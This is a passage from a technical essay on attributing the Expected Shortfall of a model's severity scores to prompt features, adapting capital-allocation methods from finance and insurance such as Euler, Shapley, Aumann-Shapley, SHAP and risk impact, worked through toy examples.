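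But a feature such as a rude tone earns no return, and scaling a feature is also less natural than scaling an investment. A weight of 1.1 means that the feature adds 10% more severity whenever it occurs, not that it occurs in 10% more prompts. Giving the odd phrasing this weight raises ES from 51 to 56. If the phrasing instead spread to one more prompt, which had scored 0, ES would stay at 51, because the ten worst prompts already contain the phrasing. *Capital allocation for portfolios with non-linear risk aggregation* describes a similar problem in insurance. It calls the assumption of free scaling unrealistic there and models risks that do not grow in proportion to the amount of business. The Euler rule does not apply directly to the resulting risk functions.

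A developer can more often remove a feature, for example by filtering prompts, than scale it. Kromer and Overbeck adapt Tasche's requirement to parts that are either present or absent, and find that a suitable rule then exists for any risk measure. The removal effect works because, if removing part $i$ lowers the return by $m_i$ and the risk by a positive amount $r_i$, including the part improves the ratio of return to risk exactly when $m_i/r_i$ is higher than $R/f$. Tasche's reasoning therefore supports removal effects for yes-or-no decisions. In Example A, the removal effects are 1 and 49, which do not add up to 51.

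### Coalitions with fractional members

Denault started from fairness between the divisions of a firm. Buch and Dorfleitner's *Coherent risk measures, coherent capital allocations, and the gradient allocation principle* lists his three axioms. No group of parts may receive more than its own risk ("no undercut", which is the core condition). Parts that add the same risk to every coalition must receive equal shares (symmetry). A part that never varies must receive its constant value (riskless allocation). Under this last axiom, a fixed instruction that adds 3 to every score would get a share of 3, which would settle one earlier question.

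The core condition alone leaves a lot of room. In Example A the stand-alone ES is 2 for the rude tone and 50 for the odd phrasing, so the rude tone may receive anything from 1 to 2. Denault narrowed the choice by letting parts join a coalition in fractions. Boonen, De Waegenaere and Norde (2019), in *A generalization of the Aumann-Shapley value for risk capital allocation problems*, write the stronger condition for shares $a_i$ as

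$$\sum_i \lambda_i a_i \le f(\lambda)\quad\text{for all } \lambda_i \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

with equality when every $\lambda_i$ is 1. The Shapley shares fail it. With the rude tone at full strength and the odd phrasing at half strength, ES is 26, but the Shapley shares assign this combination $1.5+24.75=26.25$.

If $f$ has partial derivatives at full strength, where every $\lambda_i$ is 1, only one allocation can pass. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is never negative, and it is zero at full strength. The inequality also holds for weights above 1, because $f$ is homogeneous of degree one and the weights can be scaled down. The gap is therefore smallest at full strength, so its partial derivatives there are zero and $a_i=\partial f/\partial \lambda_i$. These are the Aumann-Shapley shares, and for a homogeneous measure they are also the Euler shares. Boonen and colleagues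 credit this result to Jean-Pierre Aubin's 1979 work.

The argument does not use symmetry, which the Euler rule generally lacks. Buch and Dorfleitner prove that, under smoothness conditions, the Euler rule is symmetric for all portfolios only if the risk measure is linear, in which case diversification never reduces risk. One of their examples has two independent assets, each with an ES of 4/3 over its worst ninth of outcomes. Symmetry requires equal shares for two assets that add the same risk to every coalition containing neither. These assets meet that condition because the only such coalition is the empty one, but their Euler shares are 0.980 and 0.960. Buch and Dorfleitner conclude that the symmetry axiom is too strong.

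For a model, the fractional condition concerns scores that no real prompt receives. An odd phrasing at half strength would add 25 instead of 50. That is easy to compute, but there may be no such phrasing for a user to type. An analyst who considers only whole features has no reason to impose the condition, so the range from 1 to 2 remains.

### Shares that combine like the parts

Kalkbrener (2005), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Capital Allocation*, derived the Euler rule from three axioms, without using returns or coalitions. Let $\Lambda(Y\mid X)$ be the share of a part $Y$ in the risk of a total $X$, with $\Lambda(X\mid X)=\rho(X)$. Shares must be linear, so that the share of $Y+Z$ is the share of $Y$ plus the share of $Z$, and half of $Y$ receives half the share. Under the diversification axiom, no part's share may exceed its stand-alone risk $\rho(Y)$. Shares must also respond continuously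 to small changes in the total.

To see why this leaves only the slope, treat $X+\varepsilon Y$ as if it were a part of $X$. The diversification axiom caps its share at $\rho(X+\varepsilon Y)$, and linearity splits that share in two:

$$\rho(X+\varepsilon Y)\ \ge\ \Lambda(X+\varepsilon Y\mid X)\ =\ \rho(X)+\varepsilon\,\Lambda(Y\mid X).$$

Rearranging this for a small positive $\varepsilon$ shows that the share of $Y$ is at most the slope of the risk as $Y$ grows, and a small negative $\varepsilon$ shows that it is at least the slope as $Y$ shrinks. If the two slopes are equal, the share must equal their common value.

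Kalkbrener also proves that an allocation meeting his main axioms exists if and only if the risk measure is subadditive and homogeneous, which excludes VaR. Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, shows that VaR can fail subadditivity even for independent losses with continuous distributions. In his example, two losses each have a VaR of 98 at the 99% level, but their sum has a VaR of about 203.2, so no split of that total can keep both shares within the losses' stand-alone VaRs. Tasche's theorem about return and risk doesn't need subadditivity, so it still supports the Euler shares of VaR wherever VaR is smooth. The choice of axioms can therefore restrict the choice of risk measure. Kalkbrener, Lotter and Overbeck, in *Sensible and efficient capital allocation for credit portfolios*, similarly state that any allocation satisfying their three axioms belongs to a coherent risk measure.

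Linearity suits text rather well because it keeps the other features' shares unchanged when words are regrouped into phrases. Csóka and Pintér (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Fair Risk Allocation*, object that it is "strange and strong" to assume that a division's share never depends on how the rest of the firm is divided. Their objection is reasonable for a firm with established divisions, but the boundaries between features of a prompt are much more arbitrary, and an explanation that changes with those boundaries is hard to trust.

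The diversification axiom is powerful only because it applies to every mixture of the parts as well as to the parts themselves. In Example A, the Shapley shares satisfy it for both features but not for the rude tone plus half of the odd phrasing. They assign that mixture more than its own ES, just as they did under Denault's condition.

### Axioms that lead to Shapley

Csóka and Pintér consider only parts that are either fully included or left out. They prove that, for coherent risk measures, the Shapley allocation is the only rule with three properties. The shares must add up to the total risk. Parts that make the same difference to every coalition must receive the same share (equal treatment, which Denault calls symmetry). And if neither a part's stand-alone risk nor its contribution to any other coalition rises, its share must not rise (strong monotonicity).

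The economist Peyton Young had proved this in 1985 for all sets of coalition values. Coherent risk measures produce only some of those sets, and more allocation rules may satisfy the same axioms on a smaller class, so Csóka and Pintér needed a new proof. They start from coalition values for which all parts are interchangeable, so that equal treatment and full allocation fix the shares. They then alter the values in steps, each changing only what one group of parts contributes. By strong monotonicity, the shares of parts outside that group do not change. Any parts that belonged to every altered group are still interchangeable, so they split what remains equally.

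Csóka and Pintér are less convinced by Shapley's original axioms, in particular linearity across games. When two severity scores are added, a coalition's ES for the total is usually not the sum of its ES for each score, because the outputs that are worst on one score need not be worst on the other. Csóka and Pintér knew of no proof that the Shapley rule is the only risk allocation rule that satisfies the original axioms.

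Their main result is that no rule for coherent measures can satisfy both the core condition and strong monotonicity. If one did, averaging it over all relabellings of the parts would give a rule that also had equal treatment. That rule would have to be Shapley, but Shapley shares are not always in the core. In their example, three assets have gains between 0 and 1, and risk is measured by the worst scenario alone. Each asset alone might gain nothing, as might the first and third together. The second asset combined with either or both of the others always gains at least 1. The Shapley rule divides this guaranteed gain into 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first two assets therefore receive 5/6 between them, although they could guarantee 1 without the third.

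Either property can matter to a developer. Imagine a model with two test prompts and an ES that covers only the worse one:

| | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Prompt B | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Feature 1's Euler share is 1, its contribution to the severity of prompt A. After retraining, feature 1 lowers that severity by 1 instead of raising it, and nothing else changes. Prompt A now scores 9, so prompt B becomes the worst output and feature 1's Euler share rises to 5, even though the change in feature 1 improved the model. Feature 1's Shapley share falls from 3 to 2.5, as strong monotonicity requires. The Euler share of 5 correctly gives feature 1's contribution to the new worst output, but it would be a poor measure of progress between model versions.

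For a bank, the same conflict creates bad incentives. Csóka and Pintér construct a case with five divisions in which every rule that satisfies the core condition rewards one division for reporting a worse result. But equal treatment can give two features equal shares even when one contributes more to the worst outputs. The Shapley allocation did this in the example by Balog and colleagues, giving equal shares to two of the three business units although one lost 3 and the other 4 in the worst scenario.

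Guan, Tsanakas and Wang (2022) prove another impossibility result, also from a set of properties that each seem natural on their own. The weaker form of one property prevents the capital allocated to one business line from rising when the firm reduces its exposure to another. Only the trivial allocation based on the mean satisfies all the properties, and in Example A it would make the rude tone twice as important as the odd phrasing.

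### Kinks, offsets and switches

All three routes to the Euler rule assume that $f$ has a slope at the actual weights. Buch and Dorfleitner, following Tom Fischer, point out that a subadditive and homogeneous measure that is differentiable at every portfolio must be linear, so a tail measure cannot have slopes everywhere. For ES, the slope can fail to exist at the zero portfolio. As a part's weight rises from zero, the slope is the average of the part's worst 1%. As the weight rises to zero from below, the slope is the average of its best 1%, and the two agree only if the part never varies. Whether ES has a slope at the actual weights therefore depends on the data.

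Sui and Tang show how the allocation rules fail, using three invented capital charges on two trades with sizes $w_1 = w_2 = 1$.

- Maximum: the charge is the larger of $w_1$ and $w_2$. This is also the ES of two equally likely scenarios, with losses of $w_1$ and $w_2$, when the tail covers only the worse one.
- Fixed offset: the charge is the larger of $2+w_1+w_2$ and $1+3w_1+2w_2$, so even an empty portfolio costs 2.
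- Conditional switch: the charge is $w_1+w_2$ if the first trade is smaller than the second, and $2w_1+w_2$ otherwise.

| Rule | Full charge | Empty charge | Euler | Path integral | Shapley | Removal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 0 | any split of 1 | ½, ½ by convention | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| Fixed offset | 6 | 2 | 3, 2 | 7/3, 5/3 | 5/2, 3/2 | 3, 2 |
| Conditional switch | 3 | 0 | none | none | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |

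The path integral is also called the Aumann-Shapley rule. At the tie in the maximum, the possible slopes run from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and together form the Clarke generalised gradient.

With the offset, the slope is still unique, but the parts no longer add up to the total. Past data can have the same effect. In another of Sui and Tang's examples, the charge is the larger of today's position and 1.5 times the average of today's position and a stored past position. If the stored position is 3 and today's is 1, the charge is 3. Today's position accounts for 0.75 of it, and the other 2.25 would remain even if the bank sold everything.

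The conditional switch is homogeneous of degree one, but the Euler rule still fails on it. The charge is 3 when the trades are equal but drops to just under 2 if the first trade shrinks even slightly, so it has no slope there. The trades stay equal as they grow together from zero, so every point on the path is at such a jump and the path integral has no slopes to add up. The Shapley allocation uses only the four coalition values, 0, 2, 1 and 3, which give shares of 2 and 1.

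The ES of a plain sum can have kinks but never jumps. A severity scale that adds an extra amount once one feature outweighs another could jump, but severity would then no longer be a plain sum.

Sui and Tang also tested the path integral and Shapley rules on the eleven financial frameworks, seven of which had defeated the Euler rule. A rule holds in a framework if its shares add up to the charge, either in general or for a restricted set of portfolios.

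| Rule | Holds in general | Holds on a restricted set | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Path integral | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Shapley | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The path integral fails only for the standardised approach of the newer Basel trading rules, which contains switches. The Shapley allocation must be restricted where removing a trade would leave the formula undefined, for example by putting a negative number under a square root. These results concern mathematical models of the rulebooks, not the software that banks run.

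The table shows only whether the shares add up, so it is not a reason to prefer Shapley. For ES on a finite set of scenarios, the shares from all three rules add up in general, provided that someone chooses a slope wherever there is a tie. Example A has no such tie, yet Shapley divides its ES differently from the other two. The fact that shares add up to the total is therefore no evidence that the allocation is the right one.

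### Choosing an allocation at a tie

Kromer and Overbeck extend part of Tasche's theorem to risk measures without a unique slope. If the risk measure is continuous and convex, every allocation based on one of its supporting slopes is suitable, under a slightly modified definition of suitability. A suitable allocation therefore still exists, but there may be many.

Boonen and colleagues propose a way to pick one. They divide each part into $n$ equal steps, add the steps one at a time, assign each increase in risk to the part whose step caused it, and average over all possible orders. With $n=1$ this is the Shapley allocation. As the steps become smaller, the average converges to the Aumann-Shapley allocation wherever that exists. In Example A, the rude tone's share is 1.5 with whole steps, 1.33 with half steps and 1.09 with steps of a tenth, and it approaches the Euler share of 1. The excess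 over 1 comes entirely from orders in which some of the rude tone is added before any of the odd phrasing, and smaller steps make it unlikely that much of the rude tone is added that early.

The limit also exists at ties, for every coherent distortion risk measure on a finite set of scenarios. Boonen and colleagues call it the Weighted Aumann-Shapley value. Orders with many small steps keep the parts at almost the same level, so only the slopes next to the tie matter in the limit. The limit weights each slope by the fraction of directions away from the tie in which that slope applies.

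One of their examples has two parts, three scenarios and an ES over the worst 10%.

| Probability | Part 1 | Part 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 45% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The tail contains the whole of the first scenario and another 5% from either the second or the third, which tie. Taking the 5% from the second scenario gives Euler shares of 1 and 4, and taking it from the third gives 2 and 3. The two parts allow only two directions away from the tie, so the weighted value is the midpoint, 1.5 and 3.5. The Shapley shares are 2.5 and 2.5, which lie outside the range of possible Euler shares, so no way of breaking the tie would make the two rules agree.

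When scenarios tie for the worst, even the sign of a part's share can be undetermined. In another example, with three parts and a total risk of 1, four scenarios tie. The second part's share is −1 in one of them and +1 in another. The weighted value gives the three parts ½, 0 and ½.

Boonen and colleagues also describe alternatives. Bogdan Grechuk starts from Kalkbrener's axioms and selects a central point of the set of admissible allocations. Gulick and colleagues minimize the expected losses beyond the allocated capital, in a fixed order of priority. Cherny and Orlov use the slope in one direction only, which always exists, but these slopes usually do not add up to the total. Each rule gives a definite answer at a tie by adding a convention that is not part of the risk measure.

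A unique allocation therefore requires a list of axioms and a risk measure that is smooth at the scores in question. ES is smooth at the scores in Example A, but the rude tone's share is either 1 or 1.5, depending on the axioms.

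## How are the rules extended to models whose features interact?

All the allocation rules so far start from the amount each feature adds to the severity score. Most fitted models have no such amounts, because the effect of one feature depends on which others are present. For example, an odd phrasing might get past a model's refusals only when the prompt's tone is rude. The score is then a general function $g(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ of the features, and ES does not split directly into one part per feature.

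### Example B

Example B uses the same 1,000 prompts as Example A. The rude tone (feature 1) occurs in 500 of them, the odd phrasing (feature 2) in ten, and both in five. The rude tone still adds 2, but the odd phrasing now adds 50 only if the tone is rude as well. With $x_i=1$ when feature $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent, the severity score is

$$g(x_1,x_2)=2x_1+50x_1x_2 .$$

Five outputs score 52, another 495 score 2, and the remaining 500 score 0. At the 99.5% level, the tail consists of the five prompts with both features, so ES is 52. Two of those points clearly belong to the rude tone. The other 50 arise only when both features are present, and the methods below differ mainly in how they treat them.

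### Why the slopes no longer add up

The Euler rule put a weight on each feature's amount. The nearest equivalent here puts the weight on the feature itself, inside the model. Near full strength, the ES of Example B is then

$$f(u_1,u_2)=2u_1+50u_1u_2 ,$$

and its slopes at $(1,1)$ are 52 for the rude tone and 50 for the odd phrasing. They sum to 102, almost twice the ES.

Euler's theorem requires that doubling every weight doubles the risk. Doubling both weights in Example B doubles the first term from 2 to 4 but quadruples the second from 50 to 200, so ES rises from 52 to 204 instead of 104. A product of $k$ features is homogeneous of degree $k$, so the slopes count it $k$ times. In Example B, they count the 2 once and the 50 twice. A single feature with a curved effect causes the same problem. If the score is $x^2$, the feature's value times its slope is $2x^2$, twice the score.

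Euler shares still add up to the total risk in a nonlinear model if doubling all the inputs doubles the output. Pesenti, Tsanakas and Millossovich (2018), in *Euler allocations in the presence of non-linear reinsurance*, discuss a contract that pays the part of an insurer's total loss between two of its percentiles. The payout is not a sum over the lines of business, but it doubles when all the losses double because the percentiles double too. The Euler shares would not add up if the contract had a deductible fixed in dollars. Contracts rarely define their limits as percentiles, although Pesenti and her co-authors think it reasonable that firms set them roughly in proportion to their losses. A model that scores prompts has no comparable reason to scale this way, and Chen notes that the Euler rule does not carry over directly to general nonlinear models.

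### Input times gradient

Tsanakas and Millossovich (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis using risk measures*, keep the slopes and drop the requirement that they add up. They add a small random shock to one input and measure how fast the risk measure of the output changes. The shock they use most is proportional to the input, which makes the result the slope in $u_i$ from above. For ES, with smoothly spread scores, it equals

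$$S_i=E\Big[x_i\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}(x)\ \Big|\ \text{tail}\Big].$$

A feature's extended Euler share is the average, over the outputs in the tail, of the feature's value times the slope of the score with respect to that feature. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, this product is the amount the feature adds to the score, and the average is the ordinary Euler share.

A feature that is either present or absent has no slope, because it has no values in between. Tsanakas and Millossovich suggest joining the two values with a straight line, and concede that any such choice is subjective. With the straight line, input times gradient is the amount by which an output's score drops if someone deletes the feature from that prompt. Deleting the rude tone from one of the five worst prompts in Example B lowers the score from 52 to 0, and deleting the odd phrasing lowers it from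 52 to 2. Either deletion removes the 50 points that arise only when both features are present, so the method credits those points in full to each feature. The resulting figures of 52 and 50 correctly measure what each deletion would achieve, but they aren't shares of 52, since they add up to 102.

The sensitivities can exceed the total ES by as much in a more realistic model. Tsanakas and Millossovich simulate an insurer with two lines of business, whose combined claims are multiplied by an inflation factor. A reinsurer covers part of the cost but may default. The insurer's ES at the 99% level is 516. As fractions of ES, the sensitivities are 0.59 and 0.42 for the two lines, 1.00 for inflation and 0.05 for default, which add up to 2.06. Raising the inflation factor by 1% has the same effect on the insurer's losses as raising all claims by 1%, so the same losses are counted under both inflation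 and the two lines. Tsanakas and Millossovich accept this because they want to rank the inputs, not divide the risk among them.

The ranking also needs careful interpretation, because inflation comes first although it hardly varies in the simulation. To show why, Tsanakas and Millossovich split each sensitivity into two parts. One is the sensitivity to a constant shock equal to the input's average, and the other, the deviation part, replaces $x_i$ in the formula with $x_i-E[x_i]$. At the 95% level, almost the entire sensitivity to inflation comes from the average, and the deviation part is only 0.001. The deviation part is 0.227 for the first line of business and 0.039, out of a full sensitivity of 0.043, for the reinsurer's default. A fixed instruction that appears in every prompt would have no deviation part, so this measure suits an analyst who wants to know what distinguishes the worst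 outputs from the rest. Moving the zero point of a scale, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, changes the full sensitivity but not the deviation part. A nonlinear change of scale, such as taking logarithms, can change both.

The formula fails for decision trees because their scores move in steps. The slope is zero almost everywhere, so every feature would appear harmless. Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas (2023), in *Differential Quantile-Based Sensitivity in Discontinuous Models*, derive the correct derivatives of VaR and ES for models with thresholds. When an input changes slightly, only the cases right at a threshold cross it, so an average over those cases replaces the missing slope.

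Statistical dependence between features is a separate difficulty. *Cascade Sensitivity Measures* (Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas, 2021) gives an example in which two lines of business enter an insurer's total loss identically, but claims in one of them have a rank correlation of 0.8 with inflation. Averaging slopes over the tail does not fully capture this difference. The paper's alternative applies a shock to one input, moves the inputs that depend on it, and then separates the direct effect from the indirect ones. As Pesenti and colleagues point out in the later work on discontinuous models, this implicitly treats the correlation as causal, with the shocked input driving the others. If rude prompts tend to contain odd phrasings, using the method means assuming that making a prompt ruder would also make its phrasing odder.

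### Integrating from a baseline

The Aumann-Shapley rule avoids the double counting by collecting the slopes on the way up from zero instead of reading them off at full strength. For a general model, "zero" becomes a baseline $x'$, which is a reference value for every feature. All features move together from the baseline to their actual values, and the share of feature $i$ is

$$\int_0^1 E\Big[(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\ \Big|\ \text{tail at } t\Big]\,dt ,$$

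where the tail at $t$ contains the worst outputs when the features have covered a fraction $t$ of the distance. The shares sum to the ES of the model minus its score at the baseline.

With absence as the baseline in Example B, prompts with only a rude tone score $2t$ at a fraction $t$, and those with both features score $2t+50t^2$, so the same five prompts are the worst throughout. The slopes are $2+50t$ for the rude tone and $50t$ for the other feature. Integrated from 0 to 1, they give shares of 27 and 25, which sum to 52. The interaction adds $50t$ to each slope, which averages to 25 for each feature. In the same way, a product of $k$ features contributes $1/k$ of its value to each of them, which cancels the overcounting.

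Many machine learning researchers know this calculation from integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017 to explain single predictions of neural networks. For one input $x$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt ,$$

and the attributions sum to $g(x)-g(x')$. Both formulas follow the same straight line. If the same outputs make up the tail at every $t$, the order of averaging and integrating doesn't matter, and the path integral of ES is just the average of the integrated gradients over the tail. Example B meets this condition, so both procedures return 27 and 25.

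The path integral and integrated gradients averaged over the actual tail can give different shares when the tail changes along the path. Suppose there are only two prompts and ES covers the worse one. Prompt P contains feature *a*, which adds 10. Prompt Q contains *b* and *c*, which add 20 together and nothing separately. At a fraction $t$ of full strength, the scores are $10t$ and $20t^2$, so P is worse for the first half of the path and Q for the second. The path integral gives 5 to *a* and 7.5 each to *b* and *c*. Integrated gradients use only Q, the worse prompt at full strength, and give 0 to *a* and 10 each to *b* and *c*. Both sets of shares sum to 20. The path integral gives *a* a share because P would have been the worse prompt if every feature had been at less than half strength.

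The insurance paper *Capital allocation for portfolios with non-linear risk aggregation* describes the path integral's formulas as typically intractable when homogeneity fails, and shows that the resulting shares can violate the core condition. For text, the path also runs through prompts that nobody can write. That mattered little for a plain sum, but here the shares depend on the scores assigned to those prompts. If the interpolation used $50x_1^2x_2$ in place of $50x_1x_2$, every real prompt in Example B would keep its score, but the path integral would shift some of the 50 from the odd phrasing to the rude tone.

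### Shapley shares of the risk measure

The Shapley rule needs no intermediate strengths. Chen defines the value of a coalition $S$ as the risk of the model's outputs when the features outside $S$ are held at their baseline values in every case:

$$v(S)=\rho\big(g(x_S;\,x'_{M\setminus S})\big).$$

The analyst overwrites the absent features throughout the data set, rescores it, and computes ES from the new scores. In Example B, with absence as the baseline, the coalition values are 0 for no features, 2 for the rude tone, 0 for the odd phrasing and 52 for both. The rude tone adds 2 if it comes first and 52 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 27. The odd phrasing adds 0 if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its share is 25.

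A baseline should represent a feature without randomness. For the price of a stock option, Chen uses current market conditions as the baseline, so the features' shares of the risk describe the risk of departing from those conditions. If $g$ is a fitted approximation of the severity, errors in the fit can also produce extreme outcomes. Chen handles this by adding the residual as another feature, which then receives its own share.

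Chen lists three axioms for such attributions.

- Completeness: the shares sum to $\rho(g(x))-\rho(g(x'))$, the risk of the model minus its risk at the baseline.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects $g$ receives nothing.
- Symmetry: two features with the same baseline receive equal shares if exchanging them leaves the distribution unchanged. They must therefore be alike in the data as well as in the model.

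Methods for explaining predictions are usually also expected to satisfy a fourth axiom, linearity, under which the shares for the sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each. Chen uses the standard deviation to show that a risk measure rules this out, and Example A shows the same for ES. The two parts of its score can be treated as separate models, $2x_1$ and $50x_2$, with ES at the 99% level of 2 and 50. By completeness and the dummy axiom, the rude tone must receive all of the first ES and the odd phrasing all of the second. Linearity would then require shares of 2 and 50 for the combined model, but these sum to 52 and its ES is 51. No method can satisfy all three axioms, and linearity is the easiest to give up because a risk measure that rewards diversification is nonlinear by design.

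Without linearity, Chen's three axioms no longer determine the Shapley rule uniquely. Chen notes that the Euler shares of the standard deviation of a two-part sum also satisfy all three. The Shapley formula still assumes a different kind of linearity, in the coalition values. Chen says this may not be a strict requirement and defends it mainly because it keeps the explanation transparent. This practical argument is weaker than the uniqueness theorem behind the ordinary Shapley value.

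Whether a model's prediction rises or falls with a feature does not determine the sign of that feature's share, because a standard normal variable and its negative have the same distribution and hence the same risk. Chen therefore states monotonicity in terms of coalition values, so that a feature that never lowers the risk of any coalition cannot receive a negative share.

### Splitting the score before measuring the risk

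Godin, Hamel and colleagues (2023), in *Risk allocation through shapley decompositions, with applications to variable annuities*, reverse the order of the two steps. They first divide each individual outcome among the sources of risk and only then apply a risk measure. For a severity score, let $C_j(x)$ be feature $j$'s Shapley share of the single score $g(x)$, with absent features set to zero. By construction, every output satisfies

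$$g(x)=g(0)+C_1(x)+\dots+C_n(x).$$

The score is again a sum of terms, $C_j$, which now vary from prompt to prompt. The rules for additive scores apply unchanged. Each term's Euler share is its average over the tail, so the shares sum to ES minus $g(0)$.

The same argument covers ordinary SHAP values. Write $\phi_0$ for the average score and $\phi_j(x)$ for the SHAP value of feature $j$, so that $g(x)=\phi_0+\sum_j\phi_j(x)$ for every output. Put a weight on each term:

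$$f(u_0,\dots,u_n)=\mathrm{ES}\Big(u_0\phi_0+\sum_j u_j\,\phi_j(x)\Big).$$

Doubling all the weights doubles every score and therefore ES, however complicated the model that produced the terms. Euler's theorem applies, the slope in $u_j$ is the average of $\phi_j$ over the tail, and the slope in $u_0$ is $\phi_0$. Hence

$$\mathrm{ES}=\phi_0+\sum_j E\big[\phi_j(x)\mid\text{tail}\big].$$

Tail-averaged SHAP, which averages the SHAP values of the worst outputs, is therefore the Euler allocation of ES to the SHAP terms. As with any Euler allocation of ES, the slopes are unique only if the averages don't depend on which of the outputs tied at the edge of the tail are included.

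In Example A, the rude tone's SHAP value is −1 in five of the ten worst outputs and +1 in the other five, so it averages 0. The odd phrasing's SHAP value averages 49.5 over the same ten outputs. These two averages and the mean score of 1.5 sum to the ES of 51. The Euler shares of the original amounts were 1 for the tone and 50 for the phrasing. The SHAP shares are lower because SHAP measures each feature from its average effect, which is 1 for the tone and 0.5 for the phrasing. Those average effects are included in $\phi_0$, the mean score, instead.

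In Example B, setting absent features to zero gives all five worst outputs the same Shapley split, 27 and 25, so the averages over the tail are also 27 and 25. Ordinary SHAP replaces absent features with averages instead of zeros and gives the larger share to the odd phrasing. On the two prompts P and Q, Godin and colleagues' method gives the three features 0, 10 and 10, because it considers only the worst output. Chen's method gives each feature 6.67, because it picks the worse prompt again for every coalition, and P is the worse one whenever *b* or *c* is missing.

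Through this identity, tail-averaged SHAP inherits some of the Euler rule's guarantees. For example, Godin and colleagues mention that no term can receive more than its own ES. However, these guarantees apply to SHAP terms, and nobody can enlarge a SHAP term by 10% the way an investor enlarges a holding. Making the rude tone stronger or more common changes several terms at once. Tasche's theorem about which part to expand therefore holds for tail-averaged SHAP but is no practical help in choosing what to change.

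*Capital allocation for portfolios with non-linear risk aggregation* uses a similar substitution for insurance. It replaces the insurer's true risk function with one that scales the existing losses proportionally. The two functions agree whenever each line of business is fully included or fully excluded, and the Euler shares of the substitute are in the core of the original. Proportional scaling has a real counterpart in insurance, because an insurer can sell a proportional share of its losses to another company, but it has none for SHAP terms.

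Godin and colleagues prefer their method to gradients because it requires no choice of shock and works unchanged for features that are either present or absent. They acknowledge that it inherits the Shapley rule's dependence on how the sources of risk are grouped.

### Keeping the joint effects separate

Dividing an interaction equally is a convention. Rosen and Saunders (2010), in *Risk Factor Contributions in Portfolio Credit Risk Models*, avoid it by giving joint effects their own terms. They use the Hoeffding decomposition, which for independent features is

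$$g(x)=E[g]+\sum_i g_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}g_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots$$

The single term $g_i(x_i)=E[g\mid x_i]-E[g]$ is the change in the expected score once feature $i$ is known. The pair term $g_{ij}$ is what remains of $E[g\mid x_i,x_j]$ after subtracting the mean and the two single terms, and terms for larger groups are defined the same way. All the terms add up to the score, so the Euler share of ES for each term is again its average over the tail. In Example B, the pair term receives 24.75 of the total ES of 52, almost half.

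Rosen and Saunders consider the joint terms useful to risk managers because each level of the decomposition corresponds to the best hedge that instruments of a given complexity can provide. A developer could read the pair term as a warning that a list of single features would be misleading. When the features are independent, SHAP divides each joint term equally among the features involved, so tail-averaged SHAP includes the same 24.75 but doesn't show it separately. The drawback of listing the joint terms is that there are so many of them. With 20 features, there are 190 pairs and more than a million terms in all.

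Frei (2020), in *A New Approach to Risk Attribution*, also turns the loss into a sum, but by following the risk factors through time. For each factor, he measures how much the loss changes in each period when only that factor moves to its next value, then adds up these changes over the periods. Euler shares of these totals follow as before. Only the effects of joint moves within a period remain unassigned. In a credit portfolio with two factors and an ES of 0.127 at the 99.5% level, the shares sum to 0.094 on average if the whole year is one period. They sum to 0.120 with 26 periods and 0.122 with 253.

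A prompt has no history, but the same procedure works along the straight path from all features absent to all features present. In Example B, a single step assigns 2 to the rude tone and 0 to the odd phrasing, which misses the interaction completely. Ten steps assign them 24.5 and 22.5. As the steps shrink, the totals approach 27 and 25, which are the integrated gradients of the five worst outputs.

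### The expected score given a feature

Finance has one more approach, which needs neither gradients nor a baseline. Martin and Tasche, in *Shortfall*, divide the ES of a credit portfolio into a systematic part, driven by common risk factors, and an unsystematic rest. The systematic part comes from the expected loss given the factors. Tasche applies the idea to single factors and calls the result the risk impact. For ES it is

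$$\mathrm{RI}(x_i)=\frac{E\big[\,E[g\mid x_i]\ \big|\ \text{tail}\,\big]-E[g]}{\mathrm{ES}-E[g]} .$$

To compute the risk impact of feature $i$, we replace each score in the tail with the average score of all prompts that share the same value of that feature. The risk impact is the distance between the tail's new average and the overall mean, divided by the distance between ES and the mean. Tasche subtracts the mean so that adding a constant to every score makes no difference. If we use the standard deviation instead of ES, the ratio becomes the variance of $E[g\mid x_i]$ divided by the variance of the score, which is the $R^2$ from regression, so the ES version is a kind of $R^2$ for the tail. Martin and Tasche proved that the risk impact never exceeds 100%, and it is zero for a feature that is independent of the score.

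In Example A, prompts with a rude tone average 2.5 and the others 0.5. The ten worst outputs include five of each, so the mean of these two averages over the tail is 1.5. This equals the overall mean, so the tone's risk impact is 0. The ten prompts with the odd phrasing average 51, and the phrasing's impact is 100%. Tail-averaged SHAP divided the excess over the mean in the same proportions. But the impacts need not sum to 100%. In Example B they sum to 51% because neither includes the joint effect.

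With correlated features, the risk impact also violates the dummy axiom. In Tasche's example of two correlated factors and two groups of loans, each factor keeps a positive impact even when the portfolio contains none of the loans that depend on it directly. This happens because knowing one factor helps to predict the other, and the risk impact doesn't separate prediction from influence. Tasche also tries a simpler ratio, the ES of the conditional expectation divided by the ES of the loss. This ratio is noticeably higher than the risk impact for both factors but ranks them almost identically.

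### What the methods cost

How much computation a method needs depends mostly on how often it has to find the tail. The table assumes 1,000 prompts (ten of them in the tail), 20 features that can be present or absent, and a path of 50 steps. One run means scoring one prompt.

| Method | Shares sum to | Model runs | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | no fixed total | 1,000 | 10 |
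| Path integral of ES | ES minus baseline score | 50,000 | 500 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over the tail | ES minus baseline score | 1,000 | 500 |
| Shapley shares of ES (Chen) | ES minus baseline score | about 1 billion | none |
| Shapley terms, averaged over the tail (Godin and colleagues) | ES minus baseline score | about 10 million | none |
| Risk impact | no fixed total | 1,000 | none |

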